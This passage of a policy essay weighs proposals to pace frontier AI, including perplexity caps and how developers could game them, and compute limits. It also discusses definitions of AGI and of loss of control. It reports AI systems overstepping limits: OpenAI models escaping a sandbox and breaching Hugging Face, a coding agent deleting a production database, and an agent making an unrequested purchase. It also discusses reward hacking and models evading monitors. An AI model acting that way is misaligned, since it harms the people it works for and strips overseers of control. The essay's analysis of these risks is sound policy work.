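which is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. The second model is no better than the first. The trick also works in reverse, because a developer could switch to longer tokens, raise its score and move away from the limit without weakening its model.

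A tester can easily fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. If the file has 4,000 characters, both models score about 0.23 per character, however they split up the text. Davidmanheim reports that several people at OpenAI quickly replied that such an adjustment was not hard and that they had not been making a specific proposal. Part of his complaint is that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

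Developers would find it harder to share a test text than a unit of measurement. OpenAI's source code is useful because models have not seen it, but OpenAI has obvious reasons not to give it to Anthropic. If developers did share a text, it could end up in their training data, and a good score might then show only that a model had memorised it. An outside body could keep the text secret and run the test itself, but it would need access to the developers' unreleased models.

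### What a limit on pretraining would miss

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving science problems or writing code, and an automatic process rewards successful attempts. Perplexity measures the model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the main point of the company's reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and thinks a complete system for pacing AI would have to address them.

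One is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

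Mowshowitz observes that the pretraining scores of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to limit this score to slightly below GPT-4's, GPT-4.5 would have exceeded the limit, but most of OpenAI's other models could have been released much as they were. Those included the first models that reason at length before answering, which were probably the largest advance of the period.

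Ivanov tried to estimate the size of this gap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the progress (uncertainty range 35% to 75%) would have continued at fixed perplexity. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

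Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, particularly if a cap left them only later training and longer reasoning as ways to improve their models. They would then put more effort into both, and the slowdown would be smaller. Halving the speed might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount. But Pachocki described holding capability below a limit until monitoring had improved, and a rule that only slows progress doesn't do that.

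Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade the limit. A company normally wants its loss to look as low as possible, but under a cap it would want the loss to look high. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks changes in training could raise the loss without making the model any weaker.

A developer could carry out a crude version of the trick with a few lines of code that make a model spread 10% of its probability evenly over all tokens and divide the other 90% as before. The right token then gets about 90% of its former probability, which raises the model's log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model that scored 0.69 would now score roughly 0.80. The most likely token would always stay the same, so someone who always chose it would notice no difference. Ivanov gives the more extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any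 text containing one but could have any level of capability in every other way.

An inspector with access to the model could catch either trick. It would be much harder to catch a company that chose a slightly odd mixture of training data and had a plausible reason for it. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, as long as nobody is deliberately sabotaging the score on a particular text. This is a large exception, because the rule would give companies a reason to sabotage their scores in this way.

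Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever the automatic scoring rewards, so if the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

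This argument weighs against draganover's. Reinforcement learning has improved models mostly by teaching them to write out long reasoning, which a monitor can read, while better pretraining lets them do more without it. A cap on pretraining might therefore produce models that are more inclined to misbehave but easier to catch. Neither Kaplan's figures nor draganover's correlations show which effect would be larger.

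Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and track three others: the overall capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last reflects his main concern, which is preventing AI from building better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. Measuring evasion directly fits the purpose of the rule better than inferring it from perplexity. But a model that was very good at evading monitors might also be good at hiding this from testers, so a low score would be less reliable than a high one.

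### Limiting research instead of models

Some critics think limits should apply to something other than finished models. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that while developers waited below a limit, their researchers would keep discovering better training methods. Once the limit rose, they could use several years of discoveries at once. Those discoveries could be used sooner if another country stole the methods and did not consider itself bound by the limit. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap compute or, failing that, to require a delay before deployment.

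Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to work out what such a cap would cover. They would limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, but leave them free to use the rest for safety research and serving customers. Companies would then have a reason to describe capabilities research as something else, so Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that includes some harmless work to one that misses work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that need little compute.

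A fixed cap on compute would weaken as training became more efficient. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better guide for this reason. A better model trained with the same compute usually has lower perplexity. The two limits could complement each other, since a cap on compute slows research and a cap on perplexity responds to what the research has achieved.

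### Other limits that depend on safety

Others proposed conditions on AI progress before OpenAI did. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. A better monitor could satisfy Pachocki's condition without satisfying either of these. For example, most citizens might understand that a superintelligence was under control and still not want one. The ban covers only superintelligence, however, so it would not apply to a model at 0.70 unless that model was already superintelligent.

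Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He was convinced partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He added that progress would still seem fast.

A fixed limit on capability and a limit on how fast it grows have different weaknesses. Developers under a fixed limit can race towards it and may arrive together, each with a strong reason to argue that the milestone has been met. If developers have only agreed to go slowly, they never reach a point where they have to stop, so capability would eventually overtake safety research if that research stalled. Amodei (2026) seems to recognise this, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that whether people lose control of a model depends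 on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Both companies could gain or lose from the rules they propose. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserves the current order benefits whichever company is ahead. This doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason not to let the companies both set the limit and decide when they have met the conditions for exceeding it.

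Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a policy framework from December 2026, proposes that governments set these limits. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them for government testing before release. Governments would also set graduated limits on autonomous AI research, but people could still use AI in research they direct. Safeguards and limits would become stricter as systems became more autonomous, more capable and riskier. Legislatures would give governments powers in advance to deal with other dangerous capabilities. Governments could start by demanding information and, if necessary, go on to restrict computing power or strengthen public control.

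Microsoft's framework depends less than Pachocki's on understanding a model's reasoning. Each AI agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions that its task required. Controls outside the model would enforce those permissions and keep records that others could verify. The most consequential systems would also have an external "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or shut them down. These measures don't require the model to write out its reasoning, so they could still work after chain-of-thought monitoring had failed. But someone has to notice a problem before using the brake, and an agent can do harm using only the permissions it was given.

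### When a limit could rise

Each of these proposals needs a way to decide whether its condition has been met. Stein-Perlman argues that even if it were safe to continue, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a limit that depended on such evidence would in practice be permanent, or developers would come under pressure to lower the standard.

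Pachocki's milestone is more modest than proof of safety, and developers could test it at least in part. They could train models to misbehave in secret and see how often a new monitor that hasn't been told what to look for catches them. Choosing a pass mark is difficult. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of such cases, and a model in ordinary use misbehaves in one task out of a thousand. Over a million tasks, the monitor would miss about 50 cases. That might be tolerable if the model was answering customers' emails, but not if it was designing its successor. The true number could be higher, because a model that learned to misbehave on its own may hide it in ways the test's creators did not imagine.

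## The view that no single threshold is useful

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for a threshold in AI's development and try to agree on it. Everyone discussed so far assumes that this is worth doing.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and rejects treating AI as something like a separate species. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, as people often assume. This view accepts that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI. It denies only that the transformation will start when a laboratory reaches some level of capability.

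### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and it affected the war at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement. A year later, Brockman's claim about Astra, a far more capable model, set off much the same argument.

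Their reasoning is that people care about AGI because they expect it to have enormous effects, but a test for AGI has to examine the system itself. Whether a system has those effects depends on which products companies build with it, what the law allows and how organisations change. Nobody can know this on the day of release, so people could identify a system as AGI only in retrospect, too late for the label to serve as a warning.

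Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the definition in OpenAI's charter, which depends on AI outperforming people at work. They say that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They argue that society shouldn't allow this, so no AI could do the whole job, however capable it was. They call it a "category error" to test a model in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. This goes too far, since employers routinely test applicants before giving them any authority. But they also doubt that anyone could imitate a real workplace convincingly enough to run the test, which is a more serious problem.

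They expect the economic effects to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan describes how factories adopted electricity. Owners first replaced the big steam engine with an electric one and changed nothing else, which didn't work. They took about 40 years to learn that they could deliver electric power wherever it was needed, and so lay out the factory around an assembly line. If AI follows this pattern, a country that reaches some capability six months before its rival gains little, because both still need twenty years to reorganise.

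### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who worry about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is a system's ability to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the surrounding world, which depends on what people connect the system to. A model in a sealed laboratory can therefore have great capability and almost no power.

They find both capabilities and powers in Amodei's description of "powerful AI". Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, while ordering materials and directing experiments are powers that somebody has to grant. They conclude that people can keep AI as a tool at any level of capability, and that there is no critical point after which humanity can't stay in control. Companies have business reasons not to deploy systems they can't oversee, and regulators can add to those reasons.

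On this view, the rules about what AI may do matter more than how intelligent it is. Narayanan says in the keynote that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government.

The distinction between capability and power is useful, but a system can gain power that nobody gave it. A model that is good at hacking can obtain access without permission. OpenAI's models did this when they broke out of a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, using their capability to gain power against the developer's wishes. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotent AI covers an extreme version of this. Narayanan and Kapoor need some reason to think that the extreme version won't happen, or that people will foresee it.

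### How they answer the AI of 2026

Two months after the breach, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to what could go wrong during a model's development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI would improve, and so how quickly it could get good at hacking. They now consider AI hacking an urgent risk because agents can carry it out on their own.

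Kapoor and Narayanan still think people will see serious danger coming. They take the incident as support for their view that AI's dangers grow continuously, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did. This is some evidence, but it comes from agents that were caught, and agents that hide badly are the most likely to be caught. The incident also weakens the argument from business incentives, since those incentives hadn't produced adequate precautions at OpenAI.

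They respond to rising capabilities by arguing that other things, including reliability, hold AI back. Narayanan's team measured reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose two agents each get 70% of tasks right. One always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a company can give it those and keep the rest for people. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so it would complete ten in a row less than 3% of the time. The agent benchmarks the team examined would give both agents the same score. In models released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

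Narayanan also separates four things that people tend to conflate: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. People could use one name for all four when they were far off, but need separate names as they get closer. In one sense he agrees that AGI has arrived, because he thinks existing models could transform the economy once people overcome the obstacles to using them.

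Later events have weakened part of the keynote. In July 2026 Narayanan thought language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is not a narrow problem. He could reply that he had expected AI to do best where answers can be checked, as proofs can.

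*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the latest statement of the position, announces a research organisation called STABL. Its founders expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of social change. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The founders plan to repeat the tests with better models, partly to get early warning of recursive self-improvement.

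In an important exception to their case against milestones, Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement could be a discontinuity, after which his framework might no longer apply. Anyone watching for it needs to know what counts, and he admits that the term could cover anything from a program of a kind that has existed for years, which automatically tries small changes to a model, to one that replaces all the world's AI researchers. He therefore has the same problem of definition as everyone else, but with a different term.

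*ai is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier step in the argument. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The author suspects that many of their policies are right, but rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The objection seems correct. The slow spread of electricity is a good reason to expect that offices will take a long time to reorganise around AI, but it is little evidence of whether anyone can control AI.

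### AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a related argument about research in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus, so researchers who want different things believe they are working towards the same goal. They say it also makes choices about values look like technical questions, and lets people put off deciding what a system is for, because a general system is supposed to be for everything. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. Researchers can check whether they have met a specific goal, such as detecting tuberculosis from recordings of coughs.

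General models have turned out to be a very good way to reach specific goals, and one model can now translate, write software and summarise case law. This is a strong argument for building them, but it doesn't make generality a goal in itself.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are harsher. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they trace current debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially Vinge's, and call it a "scandal" that the dream still shapes those debates. This history is incomplete, since Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and an idea's appearance in novels is not evidence against it.

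### A contested concept

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called certain concepts in politics, art and morality "essentially contested". Competent speakers disagree endlessly about how to apply them, and more facts don't settle the disagreement, because the words both describe and evaluate. Two people can agree about everything that happens in a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, since calling it one partly expresses approval.

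Aguilera Briones finds several of the same features in "intelligence" and AGI. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people mostly agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival sides recognise a common example of the disputed concept. But the partial fit is enough to predict that better AI will not settle the argument by itself.

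Aguilera Briones therefore designed a way to judge whether a definition could support a public verdict that AGI had arrived. It has five criteria:

- **Testable:** independent evaluators could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- **Broad:** it requires breadth, and nobody can quietly change the range of tasks after seeing how a system did.
- **Autonomy:** it states whether the system has to set its own goals.
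- **Standard:** it states exactly what or whom the system has to match.
- **Stable:** results from different years remain comparable.

Aguilera Briones rated one example from each of five families of definition, and also the sceptical position that no shared definition is possible or even desirable.

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Autonomy | Standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
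| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Sceptical position | Low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

None of them rates high on stability. Chollet's tests lose marks because each harder version makes old scores difficult to compare with new ones, although Aguilera Briones considers it exemplary that Chollet's team made the change publicly.

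A separate, unscored audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict on whether it has been met, who certifies that verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the definition.

Aguilera Briones's test claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under the definition based on task performance. It sounds stronger than it is because it uses the same benchmark as the psychometric definition, a well-educated adult, but doesn't require systems to match that adult across the full range of cognitive tasks.

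Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved nearly all of that test, so at least the verdict on learning efficiency would need another look. This also shows a limit to the argument from Gallie. Even if people never agree on what AGI means, new evidence completely changed the result about a year after Chollet's team fixed a test.

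### Why laws and contracts still need a line

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. At the time, such a declaration could have ended valuable rights that Microsoft held under its contract with OpenAI. The two companies later removed that consequence, which fits the sceptics' view, but they still needed something to replace it and chose dates.

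A law also has to start applying somewhere. Most countries let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, even though their judgment doesn't change overnight, and few would prefer an official to assess each voter's maturity. Lawmakers who accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about gradual change can still need a threshold, though they have to give up the idea that it marks a natural boundary.

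OpenAI's 2025 recommendations, which describe two schools of thought, show why this matters. If AI is a normal technology, ordinary policy should work, and OpenAI wants most developers to face few new rules. If superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt, OpenAI doubts that typical regulation will do much and expects to work closely with several governments. OpenAI gives no test for telling which case applies, so a company could tell regulators that AI is a normal technology while telling investors that superintelligence is coming. Aguilera Briones sees the same problem in economic definitions of AGI, which let a firm say that AGI is far off or close, depending on the audience.

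If nobody agrees on a definition, whoever uses the term first or most prominently may set one. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". If the name caught on, a ban on superintelligence would sound like a ban on products that people already use. Sinha (2026) starts from this speech in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* and wants to dismantle this kind of language because it misdirects public concern and policy. But legislators can't stop a president from using the word by avoiding it themselves, while defining it in a statute would at least tell the courts what that statute means.

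Countries without large AI companies have the most to lose. Aguilera Briones cites an index of nineteen Latin American countries that produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its investment in AI. These countries mostly adopt definitions written elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their definition when it no longer suited them, but a country that has copied a foreign definition into its rules has no say in later revisions. Aguilera Briones thinks a country needn't write its own definition if it keeps staff who can dispute an imported one and refuse changes to it, which costs much less than a data centre.

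None of these arguments for thresholds requires a single threshold for everything. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept most of them, since they want defences against specific risks such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and each risk could have its own threshold. Unlike much of the AI safety community, they think an AI that escapes control is dangerous only through particular things it might do, and is not a catastrophe in itself. If they are right, a good list of specific thresholds could replace a definition based on loss of control, but otherwise the list will fail the first time a system does something dangerous that nobody thought to include.

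## Can loss of control be defined precisely enough?

A definition based on loss of control works only if people agree on when control has been lost, and at present the same incident counts as loss of control under some definitions but not others. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the existing definitions and found no clear definition shared across the field.

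### The main definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review backed by 29 governments, describes loss of control as a situation where general-purpose AI is no longer under "anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case where recovery was possible but very costly would count as loss of control. The 2026 wording includes such cases.

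*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, adopts the new wording and bases its framework on whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments can prepare to regain control in the first case, but only prevention helps in the second.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, describes the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't mention whether they could regain that ability.

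*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors, keeps the phrase about having no clear path to regaining control and applies it to "advanced AI systems" that come to operate outside human control. It includes both cases where people passively give up control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it.

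In a 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness, which Stix and colleagues quote, Somani and colleagues instead define loss of control as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

The longest definition is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It covers any scenario in which an AI system does at least one of seven things:

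- acts against the instructions or programming of its designers or operators
- departs from rules they have set
- changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission
- goes beyond the scope they intended
- pursues goals different from the ones they intended
- undermines oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

In its *Q&A* of February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes".

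### Where the definitions differ

| Definition | Which AI | What people lose | Can they regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | General-purpose systems | Anyone's control | At extreme cost or not at all |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down | Not mentioned |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Advanced systems | Human control | No clear path |
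| RAND | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | Adequate oversight | Not mentioned |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any AI system | Obedience, or any of six other things | Not mentioned |
| IST | Frontier models | The operator's ability to prevent or limit bad outcomes | Not mentioned |

None of these definitions requires a particular level of capability. This is partly a recent change. The 2025 Singapore Consensus referred to advanced AI systems "such as AGI", but the 2026 edition dropped those words, so a developer can no longer cite it to argue that loss of control is irrelevant until AGI arrives. Stix and colleagues found other writers who seem to require AI that is smarter than humans, and some who discuss the risk only for superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which is hard to dispute because it doesn't specify how capable the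 machine must be.

Oversight is also different from control. A night guard who watches a burglary on camera from behind a locked door has oversight without control. The employees in the sealed laboratory would have only control if they could cut the power but never read what the model wrote. RAND's definition would apply to them if the model did something disastrous without their noticing, even though they could have stopped it at any time.

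The definitions also differ on whose control matters. Suppose criminals steal a model from its developer and use it to attack hospitals, and it does exactly what they tell it to. The developer has lost control of the model, but the model is not outside "anyone's control", so the International AI Safety Report's definition doesn't apply. This case belongs under misuse, which the report treats as a separate risk.

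The EU Code's wording is also ambiguous, because losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model could mean losing any one of these abilities or all three. If a model ignores its instructions but its operator can still shut it down, this counts as loss of control only on the first reading.

Stix and colleagues looked at definitions of loss of control in other industries and found even less agreement. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or a mislaid radioactive source. In cybersecurity, it can mean unauthorised access to personal data. Most of these events are recoverable, which suggests that ordinary engineering usage is closer to the EU Code than to the International AI Safety Report.

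### Three degrees of loss

Since the definitions didn't settle the matter, Stix and colleagues turned to the disasters people describe when discussing loss of control. They collected 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and kept only passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome. Most of these works never used the term "loss of control", so a passage also had to fit the definition in the EU Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, or the 2025 edition of either the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios.

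They wanted to compare the scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes while it is falling, so repairing the damage already done doesn't count.

To put numbers on the scales, they estimated the dollar cost of the 12 scenarios, out of 40, that were concrete enough. For half of these, they found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the other half they made rough calculations. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Two involve engineered pandemics and two involve failures of critical infrastructure. The others involve a large war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

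They converted each cost into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

which gives 0 for a cost of $1 and 100 for a cost of $550 trillion, their figure for extinction. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores 71, so everything from there to the end of humanity fits into the top 29 points.

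They then divided the scale into three degrees.

| Degree | What happens | Boundary | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | Below $1.4 billion, a score of 62 | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | Between the other two | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever reverse | Existential catastrophe, such as extinction | 4 |

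The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this threshold for inflation. They regard only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, and they classify two real incidents as deviation. In one, a coding system deleted a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

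Stix and colleagues defend this boundary partly because none of the 12 scenarios falls below it. That is weak evidence, because they selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and someone writing about future catastrophes has little reason to describe a deleted database. They have a better argument from the text of the EU Code, which lists loss of control among "systemic risks". Such risks must have a significant impact on the EU's market, and an unwanted purchase does not have that effect.

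A more serious problem is that they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the two can differ but consider them nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both scales, and the graph contains no more information than a list of costs. It cannot represent a program that is mild but persistent, such as one that copies itself between computers for decades, costs each victim a few dollars and resists every attempt to remove it. It also could not distinguish that program from a brief accident with the same total cost, even though people never lost the power to stop the accident.

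The three degrees have names that refer to control, but their boundaries depend on damage, so in practice the taxonomy is an impact definition limited to one type of cause. It can help an emergency planner decide how much to spend on which disasters, but it is less useful for deciding whether people can still stop a system that has not yet done any damage.

The difference matters most for the most severe incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. It could instead lock people into a dystopia or marginalise them permanently. Such a world might still have a thriving economy, in which case a dollar estimate would make the loss look small.

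Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because of what they call its "uncertain nature". Their method required each scenario to have an outcome with a monetary value, and it is hard to put one on people losing a little influence each year. They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify the day it happened.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

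In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues object that people who write about losing control rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve those goals reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner wasn't in control either, because they couldn't win reliably.

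This definition is about what people want, and AI matters only if it helps or hinders them in getting it. In the paper's analogy, farmers influence the land in order to eat, but a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after an excellent harvest.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control. One of their examples, an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C, can illustrate all four.

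Someone must be able to set the goal and change it later, for example if the staff find 20°C too cold. A working control loop must also repeatedly sense the temperature, decide what to do and act, as a thermostat connected to a heater does. If the sensor is next to a sunny window, the loop fails even though the heater works.

The heater must also be powerful enough for the coldest day of the year. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, a term from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued that a system needs enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs it. Finally, the goals of everyone involved must be aligned enough. If the building's manager earns a bonus for cutting the heating bill, the office may stay cold even though all the equipment works.

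AI can interfere with each of these requirements. A recommendation system can draw people away from the goals they set for themselves. Software that chooses what people read can distort their picture of the world, which is a failure of sensing. People who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to decide without it. An AI system can also work towards something its owner doesn't want, as when Air Canada's chatbot offered discounts against company policy.

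People can lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose a court has enough staff to check the authenticity of 100 pieces of evidence a week, but AI tools make forgery so easy that the court now receives 1,000. It can no longer reliably achieve its goal of judging cases on genuine evidence, because its surroundings produce more disturbances than it can handle. The court has lost control, even though no AI system runs it and each tool may have done exactly what its user asked.

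According to Chin and colleagues, the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, and some of their examples have already happened. In the Netherlands, AI wrongly flagged people who had applied for benefits as likely fraudsters. That system was nowhere near superintelligent and did not take power from anyone, but it worked against the government's goal of paying benefits to those entitled to them. Casper and Mindermann, by contrast, wrote in July 2026 that current AI was still not capable enough for a loss of control. Both papers can be right, because "loss of control" means different things in each.

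People can also be in control in this sense without controlling the AI. Airline passengers don't control the aircraft, but they choose a destination and reliably get there. An AI that nobody could switch off might likewise leave people in control as long as it gave them what they wanted. If they changed their minds and the AI carried on as before, they would find out they had lost control.

The definition's weakness is its breadth, since even a broken thermostat in winter meets it. Chin and colleagues deal with this by treating control as a matter of degree and always asking who is in control and at what level. A delivery driver may have lost control of the day's route while the company still controls its deliveries. They leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the people who set the goals. This is sensible in a theory that has to cover both thermostats and governments, but a regulator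 would have to set numerical thresholds for both words before using the definition. The definition is better suited to finding out what went wrong, since a failure of sensing needs a different repair from a conflict between goals.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 how people could lose control of their whole civilisation in small steps. According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit's group argues that incentives could cause the economy, culture and states to each drift away from what people want. Humans would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

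A government that depends on its citizens' taxes and labour has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. If companies that run almost entirely on AI paid most of the taxes, that reason would be weaker. The government might then spend less on schools, since fewer employers would need educated workers, and more on data centres. Each decision could be lawful, popular with investors and easy to defend. After thirty years, citizens might still vote, but no party could reverse the change and still pay for running the government.

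Gradual disempowerment is a good test of what the definitions leave out, because every AI system in it obeys its owner and has a working off switch. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill wouldn't cover it, because no system disobeys anyone. The EU Code probably wouldn't either, because people could direct, modify or shut down any single model. The International AI Safety Report's wording is hard to apply, because someone controls each system but nobody controls their combined effect.

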